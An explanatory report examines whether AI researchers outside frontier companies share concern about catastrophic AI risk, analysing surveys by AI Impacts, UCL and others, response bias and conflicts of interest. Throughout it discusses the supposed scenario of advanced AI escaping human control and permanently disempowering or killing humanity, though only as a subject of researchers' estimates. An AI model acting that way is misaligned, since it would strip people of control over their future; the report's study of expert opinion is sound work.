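# Do researchers outside AI companies share the concern about advanced AI, and what do conflicts of interest explain?

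## The question and the groups being compared

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that future systems, more capable than any human, could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Others find the fear far-fetched, premature or a distraction from harms that AI already does. The argument goes back to online forums of the 1990s, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. Some of the loudest warnings now come from employees of the companies that build and sell the most capable systems, which has raised the question of whether researchers who don't work for those companies are worried too.

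In September 2026 that second question became a public quarrel. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Critics called such warnings a sales pitch. Richard Seymour made that case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and Serazio (2026) made it again a month later in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI experts with no tie to a big company are "just as concerned" as those who have one. Surveys and public statements can provide evidence about this factual claim, but first we have to decide who counts as having no tie and what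 counts as concern.

### What the risk is

Advanced AI risk, which many writers call existential risk from AI, is the risk that AI more capable than people causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. It includes a future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about nearly the same outcomes, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Hubinger's figure covered only extinction within ten years, whereas AI Impacts sets no deadline in its general question. A researcher who answers 10% to AI Impacts has therefore made a much milder claim than Hubinger did with the same number.

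Present harms are a different subject. Deepfakes, biased policing software and invasions of privacy don't require a machine smarter than people, and researchers already understand them fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, shows roughly how specialists separate the two subjects. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of modern AI. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. Advanced AI risk is still only a small part of this narrower report, and someone can work full time on "AI safety" without having a particular view about extinction. Loss of control gets eight of some fifty pages on risks, under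 the heading of malfunctions, and most of the rest deals with matters such as fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons and jobs.

Deliberate misuse of AI could be as bad as anything Coxon fears without any AI escaping human control, for example if a state or a terrorist group used AI to design a plague. According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, many AI researchers see the danger mainly in people using AI against their enemies. In the bioweapon scenario that analysts at the RAND research institute described, humans run the attack. A broad question about catastrophe from AI includes such cases, but a question about loss of control excludes them, so two respondents who both write "10%" may have different events in mind.

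### From decades to years

For years, researchers called this subject "long-term" or "long-horizon" risk and contrasted it with "near-term" problems. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed that these labels combined four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. For example, injustice that today's algorithms contribute to could become inequality that lasts for generations, which would be a long-term effect of an existing system. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody can work productively on a problem so remote. That is a reason to work on other problems first, but it doesn't settle how large the danger could eventually be.

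"Long-horizon" also implied decades, but many of the most worried people no longer think the danger is that far off. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to place the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”辛顿*, 2026). Bengio described the same shift, from "decades or centuries" to possibly a few years, in a talk that appears in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, compared actual progress in 2025 with their earlier scenario. They calculated that, at the observed pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence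 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The wider field has moved the same way, though less far. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined answer was 2061. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the survey on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the answer from December 2024 as 2042. AI Impacts published that round only in September 2026. The date depends heavily on the question. When the survey asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

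Beliefs about how soon advanced AI will arrive are separate from beliefs about how dangerous it will be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data showing that most experts did not expect such AI soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. People can also be concerned about AI without expecting a catastrophe soon. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he also insisted that many of AI's risks are real. It would be a mistake to classify him as unconcerned or as a believer in Coxon's timetable.

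### Inside and outside the companies

Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. When critics call concern about advanced AI marketing, they mean concern expressed by these companies' staff. Other companies together employ far more AI researchers, who work on anything from chip design to fraud detection, and most of them have no frontier model to sell. Surveys usually put all company researchers into a single "industry" category.

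AI Impacts drew its survey sample from people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It suspects that staff at frontier AI companies are underrepresented among the respondents, because their employers now publish less and less in those venues. If the industry respondents turned out to be no more worried than the academics, that would be evidence about industry as a whole, but only weak evidence about Anthropic.

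An outside researcher is someone who studies AI and does not currently work for a company that builds it. This includes researchers at universities and non-profits, independent researchers, and government scientists such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute. Opinions differ within each group. In a CNN report on Scripps News, Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the most likely outcome was that everyone would die. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at another non-profit, the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, complained of "handwaving".

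Researchers often move between AI companies and jobs outside them. Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, and he worked on Google's AI team from 2013 to 2023, according to WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). Alexander lists him among the independent experts and writes that he had no affiliation with a major AI company, shortly after mentioning that he quit Google. Alexander is right if independence depends on a researcher's present employer, but plainly wrong if it depends on their whole career.

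Paul Christiano is even harder to classify. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit, and in 2024 he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Others have held two positions at once. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was for years both a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta. He now runs his own AI company and says he is not worried. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who dismisses the extinction scenarios as science fiction, works for the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council.

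Sorting people by current employer puts Hinton and Christiano outside the AI companies and LeCun inside. The rule is crude but easy to apply. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for an AI company would remove many of the people who know the systems best, including sceptics such as Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI. But under this rule, someone who leaves a company because the work frightens them immediately counts as a worried outside researcher. Such people may well be right, and they may have given up a lot of money to speak. Still, they formed their views inside, so their agreement with former colleagues is weaker evidence of independent judgement than the agreement of someone who never worked there.

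Who counts as an expert is also disputed. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has complained that news coverage treats people from the industry as the authorities on AI, whether they predict great benefits or catastrophe, and gives critics little attention. Philip Ball takes up her complaint in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Surveys have a similar problem. A sample of authors from technical conferences probably includes few linguists or sociologists, who often think the extinction debate is misguided, and few people like Soares, whose institute mostly publishes elsewhere. If so, the sample misses some of the strongest opinions on both sides.

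### Four meanings of concern

Even once the groups are defined, "as concerned as" can mean several things, and whether Alexander's claim is true could depend on which one is meant.

The simplest way to define concern is by probability. A researcher counts as concerned if they give catastrophe a sizeable chance, and 10% is a common threshold. According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents in the late 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey gave it at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least 25%. These are personal estimates about an unprecedented event, and the researchers who ran the survey warn against relying on them too heavily.

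Far fewer people name advanced AI risk as their main worry. A survey by other researchers asked more than 4,000 people who work on AI an open question, and about 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. The samples and methods differ, so the 3% and 51% figures aren't directly comparable. Both results can be true, because people can believe a disaster has a real chance of happening and still worry more, most days, about something more immediate and more certain.

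Of AI Impacts' respondents, 72% wanted more safety research. This is easy to support because it would not require anyone to stop what they are doing, and a respondent could favour it purely to make present systems more reliable.

Wanting AI development to slow down is a stronger position. When AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Choosing a slower pace doesn't necessarily mean calling for a policy to slow AI, since a person may think slower development would be better and still doubt that any government could bring it about.

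A researcher can hold any of these attitudes without the others, and the survey totals show that many do. Since 51% gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance and 63% preferred the current pace or a faster one, which adds up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents must have done both. The same calculation for safety research shows that at least 21% wanted more of it while putting the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Both results assume that similar people answered each question, and both are minimums, so the real overlaps could be much larger. A writer who uses one percentage from such a survey to report that researchers are, or are not, "worried about AI" is describing only one of these attitudes.

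### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a stake in money, career or standing that could bias what a person says or believes, whether or not it does. Pointing one out doesn't mean accusing anyone of lying. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and still regards their warnings as hype that serves the industry. Company salaries are only one such stake. A professor may have built a reputation on one view of AI, or may need the next grant, and Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* observes that people who denounce the companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs.

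The stake that company staff have in the question can also bias them in either direction. Exaggerating the danger can help their company impress investors or bring about laws that shut out smaller rivals, while playing it down can keep customers calm and lawmakers from interfering.

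## Surveys that ask researchers for the probability of catastrophe

If company salaries explained the alarm about advanced AI, researchers without those salaries should be noticeably less worried. The largest source of data for testing this is a survey that AI Impacts has run four times. In the 2023 round, academics and industry researchers gave the same median (middle) answer for the probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, 5%. This counts against the idea that the fear comes from working for a company, but not necessarily against the idea that it comes from working for a frontier company.

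### Four rounds since 2016

AI Impacts takes authors' names from recent papers at leading AI conferences, rather than choosing experts by reputation, and emails everyone whose address it can find. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 round, which went to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 round used the same conferences but only a random half of the authors, because a different survey was using the other half. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, and its list more than tripled, to about 20,000 addresses.

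| Round | Who got an invitation | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of authors from the same two | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Authors from the same six venues | 2,052 | 10% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. Of the 2,052 people who responded in 2024, AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580, after removing those it had invited by mistake. Its web page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, since the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

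In 2023 AI Impacts tested whether payment would increase its survey's response rate by offering 5% of its list $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and another 5% nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The payment was meant to give people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to complete the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts also sent an announcement in advance and at least four reminders, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

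Response rates to the AI Impacts surveys have fallen in every round. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys sent to very long mailing lists got only around 10%. By that standard, the AI Impacts rates are normal or good. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be seriously biased, and nine out of ten people who received the 2024 survey did not fill it in.

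### What the survey asks

Every respondent gets two questions about catastrophe. In the first, which is the same for everyone, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other question has three versions, and a computer assigns one at random. All three begin with "What probability do you put on" and end with the outcome already quoted, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". What comes between them varies. In the general version it is "future AI advances causing", and in the loss-of-control version it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing". The last version repeats the general one and adds a deadline, "within the next 100 years". Grace and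 colleagues obtained these answers in 2023:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median for the loss-of-control version is twice the median for the version about AI in general. This looks contradictory, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from it can't be more likely than one from AI in general. But different people answered the two versions, and the shares in the last column differ by only four points, so most of the apparent contradiction comes from people answering in round numbers. If few people answer 7% or 8%, the median stays at 5% until half the respondents answer 10% or more, and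 then it jumps to 10%.

The same thing probably happened between 2023 and 2024. The median answer to the general question doubled in fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%. With all three versions pooled, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% to 51%. Researchers did become somewhat more worried, but this four-point rise describes the change more accurately than the doubling of the median.

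A minority of respondents give very high numbers, which pulls both means far above the medians, so neither mean represents the typical researcher's view. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68% still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher.

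The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2016 survey predates Anthropic and came six years before ChatGPT, so the recent publicity of companies that sell chatbots can't be what first led researchers to answer 5%. Concern also didn't rise steadily after that publicity began. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT became famous and researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, yet the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The newly added conferences don't explain the fall, since respondents from the two original ones held very similar opinions to the rest. Researchers did become less optimistic, with the median for an extremely good outcome falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

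Researchers may also have had something other than extinction in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 results announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, a framing critics considered exaggerated. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, partly agrees in the organization's *FAQ* (2025). She can't tell how much of the probability people assign to everyone dying and how much to permanent disempowerment, but she suspects that the share for literal extinction is low. Both outcomes count as advanced AI risk in this report, so the ambiguity matters less for comparing researchers by employer than it did for the headlines.

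Grace also warns that AI experts are not experts in forecasting, and that their answers change with the wording of the questions. This is a good reason not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of the danger. It is a weaker objection to using the surveys to learn whether researchers outside the companies are worried, because people can sincerely hold a belief about the future that is wrong.

### Academia and industry

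Grace and colleagues compared academics with industry researchers on both kinds of question. For extinction or permanent disempowerment, each group had a median of 5%. For the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the medians were:

| Long-run effect | Academics | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
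| Bad on balance | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics and no more fearful. This is consistent with pay shaping opinion, since people like to think well of what they are building, but it counts against the theory that working in industry leads researchers to warn about AI.

The answers were also anonymous, so a researcher couldn't use them to impress an employer's investors or become famous, as someone might by exaggerating the danger in a magazine interview. If concern were mainly a performance for the public, it ought to shrink in private, but over a third of these researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The answers could still be distorted, because anonymity can't remove a bias that someone has already absorbed at work.

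Two groups can have identical medians and still differ in how concerned they are. Because answers bunch at round numbers, both medians could be 5% even if 35% of one group and 48% of the other answered 10% or above. Identical medians do exclude a large difference, such as a worried majority in one group and hardly any concern in the other. Grace and colleagues compared respondents by employer using medians, but the share of each group above 10% would have been more informative. They have posted the anonymised answers online, so someone else may be able to make that comparison.

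Portfolio's account of the 2024 round doesn't separate academia from industry, so the comparison dates from October 2023, when many researchers had been using chatbots for less than a year. The two groups' opinions could have diverged since then, but the overall figures changed only modestly, so there is no particular reason to think they did.

On its own, the 2023 result supports part of Scott Alexander's claim. Academics are about as concerned as company researchers, if concern means assigning a substantial probability to catastrophe. But his claim was about people with ties to the big AI companies, and the survey's "industry" category is too broad to isolate them.

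### The missing frontier staff

Company researchers took part less often than academics. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 survey, using public sources to look up their employers and other details. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. For example, if 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of respondents did.

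This may not matter much for the overall results, because the academics and industry researchers who answered gave such similar numbers. The shortage of frontier company staff is harder to fix, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants. A researcher who spent all of 2023 on unpublished work at OpenAI would not have received the 2024 invitation, so payments and reminders could not have helped.

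A simple calculation shows how little the survey could reveal about such people even if it included all of them. Suppose that frontier staff make up 5% of the field. This is an assumption for the sake of the example, and nobody should quote it as an estimate. Suppose also that 38% of everyone else gives an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which was the 2023 figure. If every single person at the frontier companies agreed with that 38%, the share for the whole field would be

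0.95 × 38% + 0.05 × 100% = 41.1%.

If none of them agreed, it would be

0.95 × 38% + 0.05 × 0% = 36.1%.

So the share of worried respondents would be five percentage points higher if all frontier-company staff were worried than if none were. Changing the question made a bigger difference in 2023, when the share giving a probability of at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. The survey therefore can't show whether Anthropic's staff are typical of researchers or unusually frightened.

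But the same arithmetic counts against the view that company insiders are the source of the concern. If only frontier staff were worried, and every other researcher gave catastrophe less than a 10% chance, frontier staff would have to make up at least 38% of respondents to produce the total of 38%. They are probably a much smaller share. Even if they were 5% of the sample, they could account for at most 5 of the 38 points. Almost all of the concern that AI Impacts measured must therefore belong to people who don't work for a frontier company. This holds whatever frontier staff believe, and it doesn't depend on the coarse medians or on comparing academia with industry.

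### The people who did not answer

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future, which would make the survey overstate how common their worry is.

In the 2024 result, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but this error could produce that figure even if the true share were only 41%. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people invited, 410 were worried and 590 were not, and that the worried were one and a half times as likely to reply, at 12.4% compared with 8.3%. AI Impacts would then receive about 51 answers from the worried and 49 from the unworried, which matches both the survey's actual 10% response rate and its 51% result.

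The general rule is to turn the percentage into odds and divide by the difference in willingness. Odds of 51 to 49 are about 1.04. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.69, which corresponds to 41%. A stronger bias would do more damage:

| Worried people's likelihood of answering, compared with others | True share behind an observed 51% |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 61% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
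| About 3 times as likely | 25% |
| About 9 times as likely | 10% |

Correcting for a moderate bias would therefore lower the headline figure by ten points and still leave a large minority worried. Concern would be rare only if the bias were very large.

Several facts about the 2023 round suggest that the results weren't skewed by sceptics leaving because of the questions about extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit on reaching those questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also calculated that the median would still have been 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the extinction question.

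A much larger group never opened the survey. The vague invitation makes it less likely that their views on extinction risk kept them away, since most recipients had no way of knowing that the questions would cover it. Some will have guessed, because the emails linked to earlier rounds and included the names of researchers whom people interested in AI safety might recognise. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

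A stricter test is to remove every respondent who might have taken part because of a strong interest in the subject. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal", the top answer, about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the 2023 share from 38% to about 31%. That overcorrects, because any fair sample of AI researchers would include some people with a strong interest in the subject. The median probability given for extinction was still 5% among respondents who had thought about the matter only a little or very little.

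Respondents also differed from non-respondents in other ways. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, but seniority made little difference to opinion in this survey. Women's share of respondents was 66% of their share of non-respondents, and the women who answered expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Women are only about a tenth of the field, so their underrepresentation can't have changed the results much. People in Asia were also slightly underrepresented, and they tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, which would make the survey understate the concern.

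Some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to participate. Twelve used it, and two said their reasons included wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as its use in arguments for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of nearly 20,000 are too few to show how common such refusals are. A boycott by critics of the extinction debate is still the most plausible reason the figures could be too high, and none of the demographic comparisons would detect it.

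On this evidence, a bias of 1.5 seems plausible, but a bias of nine doesn't. It would be reasonable to read the 2024 result as around 40% or 50%, but not to dismiss it because nine in ten people didn't answer.

In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter answered an objection to the 2023 response rate by saying that missing answers interfere less with comparisons between questions than with the absolute numbers. A similar point applies to comparisons between university and company researchers. If worried people in both groups were more willing to respond, both medians would be too high, but the comparison would still hold unless the bias differed between the groups. It could have differed, since company researchers responded less often and may have had their own reasons for declining, such as an employer's rules about talking to outsiders. The sample of non-respondents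 doesn't show whether it did, because it covers only where those people worked, not what they thought.

### Lower numbers from other surveys

AI Impacts has never obtained a median below 5% from any version of its catastrophe questions, but a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, described by Grace and colleagues, obtained a median of 2%. Zhang's team wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2016. The 524 who took part divided 100% among the same five long-run outcomes, including "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the outcome to which the 2% refers. No obvious difference in design explains why this is lower than AI Impacts' 5%. Because the answers are such small round numbers, a modest change in who responds could move a median from 2% to 5%, so all these medians are probably best treated as "a few per cent".

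In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked the narrower question of how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. Their AI experts gave a median of 3%, with a statistical margin of about 0.5% to 10%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The deadline and the restriction to extinction should both lower the answers, so the experts' 3% doesn't necessarily conflict with AI Impacts' 5%. The gap between the two groups shows that people who don't work in AI can be much less worried than AI experts, but it can't show whether the experts know something the superforecasters don't or have talked each other into worrying.

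A third survey, also from 2022, covered people who publish at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. Julian Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who answered, 36% agreed. "Plausible" is vague, and a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war might not end humanity. But here too, roughly a third of a broad group of researchers took the possibility of an enormous disaster seriously.

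These surveys are consistent with a substantial minority of the general research community being worried about advanced AI. They make it harder to claim that most researchers are worried. The 2024 figure of 51% is barely a majority, and it supports that claim only if 10% is the right threshold for concern and non-response did not bias the result.

### A survey of safety researchers in 2021

Surveys of the whole field reach few people at the frontier companies, so an alternative is to write to them directly. In 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the answers from the 44 who replied.

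Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first asked about this happening because of too little technical research on AI safety, and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were roughly 30% and 40%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of AI Impacts, because Bensinger's questions also cover futures that fall far short of their potential without extinction or a loss of control. Still, the specialists' lower median was four times the 5% that AI Impacts found for the general field in 2022 and 2023.

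Was this because some of them worked for AI companies? Bensinger marked each answer with the person's employer where the person had given it. The employers that appeared were:

- OpenAI;
- the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford;
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the rest of UC Berkeley;
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute;
- Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also helped to pay for AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

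No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, so the survey has no identifiable results for that company. Some respondents named no employer, and any of them could have worked there or at OpenAI. The 44 answers are spread over five named employers and an unnamed group, so an average for OpenAI alone would depend on a handful of people, and one extreme answer could change it greatly. The survey is therefore no substitute for the missing frontier sample. It is also five years old, and it went only to people who had already chosen to work on the risk, so it wasn't a random sample of any organization's staff.

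That choice probably explains much of why the numbers are so high. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the results had expected people to give higher estimates in anonymous surveys than under their own names, but noticed that three earlier anonymous surveys, including AI Impacts' own, had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. Anonymity can't explain that difference, but the choice of respondents easily could. The Harvard audience mentioned earlier is an even more extreme example. Before the event, its mean estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the audience's self-selection first among the likely reasons.

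Selection by interest is different from a financial stake in an AI company. Of the five employers named in Bensinger's results, only OpenAI built and sold AI systems. The other four were universities, a non-profit and a grant-maker, and their staff were independent of AI companies in the sense Alexander meant. They may have had other reasons to believe in the danger, including careers that depended on it.

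## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

AI Impacts names a catastrophe and asks researchers how likely it is, and about half give it at least a 10% chance. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. AI Impacts' own data help to explain how the two results fit together. Neither team found that researchers at companies were more worried about extinction than those at universities.

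### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers posted to an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with two reminders and no payment.

This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys, because the list included anyone who had posted a paper in one of four AI subjects. Some were engineers who apply AI in other fields or social scientists who study its effects. Of the 4,260 people in the final analysis, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. They came from 92 countries, though the questionnaire was only in English.

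O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. 5.3% of those emailed, or 5,318 people, finished it. The analysis used only the 4,260 completed questionnaires (4.3%) from people who had ticked a consent box. For comparison, about 13% of the addresses that AI Impacts emailed in 2023 produced a finished questionnaire.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey in the AI Impacts FAQ for its low response rate, for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and for reporting no effort to measure non-response bias. She also complained in 2025 that the choice of people to survey was not transparent, but the 2026 paper explains how the team built its list.

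Even with a low response rate, only a very large bias in who responded would change the main result. If people whose greatest worry was extinction had been half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The responses are now more than two years old, so they can't reflect any effect the resignations and public warnings of 2026 may have had on what researchers worry about most.

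### What the researchers wrote

The team wanted to turn 3,718 written answers into percentages and first tried software that sorts texts by topic, but the results were unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers as the main person categorising them, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

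| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

The 3.4%, about 126 people, understates concern about advanced AI because the team spread related answers over several categories. "Alignment and control" covers whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control. A further 2.0% mentioned superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% had unspecified fears about safety, and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment. One answer in the safety category was that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

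These categories and existential risk add up to 12.0%. That is a maximum, because one answer could count in several categories and some answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. The total is still higher than the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single category, so the ranking in the table depends heavily on how finely the team divided each subject.

A fair comparison combines the other categories too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about how people use AI therefore outnumbered worries about advanced AI by at least two to one, however the coder sorted the borderline cases.

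"Malicious use" can include enormous disasters. Karanam notes that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they had in mind, so someone who feared an engineered plague could be in the same category as someone who feared spam. But one respondent in this category wrote that rogue superintelligence didn't worry them at all, and that the problem was people using much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit.

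O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their question doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because respondents could name only one worry and may have had others. In addition, 51% of them agreed that AGI was inevitable. It is safer to conclude that, in the summer of 2024, few researchers thought first of extinction when asked what worried them about AI.

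### Universities compared with companies

According to Karanam, similar shares of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk as a concern. If working at a company taught researchers to fear extinction, or if they talked about it to promote their employers' products, the share should have been higher in industry.

The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. If people outside universities answered the open question as often as everyone else, they gave about 855 of the 3,718 answers. Even if all 855 came from company researchers, chance could create or hide a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. The survey can therefore rule out that company researchers named existential risk twice as often as academics, but not that they named it a third more often.

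O'Donovan and colleagues did find some differences between the two groups:

- A larger share of company researchers thought the public was too worried about AI's risks.
- 7% of them named hype as a worry, compared with 4% of university researchers.
- 9% named jobs, compared with 7%.
- Almost none named environmental harm, compared with 2% at universities.

The answers about public worry are the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts, since people trying to sell AI by frightening the public would be unlikely to complain that the public was too frightened. The answers fit a bias towards reassurance better, although another explanation may be that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to take jobs at AI companies. The question was about AI's risks in general, so the answers don't show what company researchers thought about extinction.

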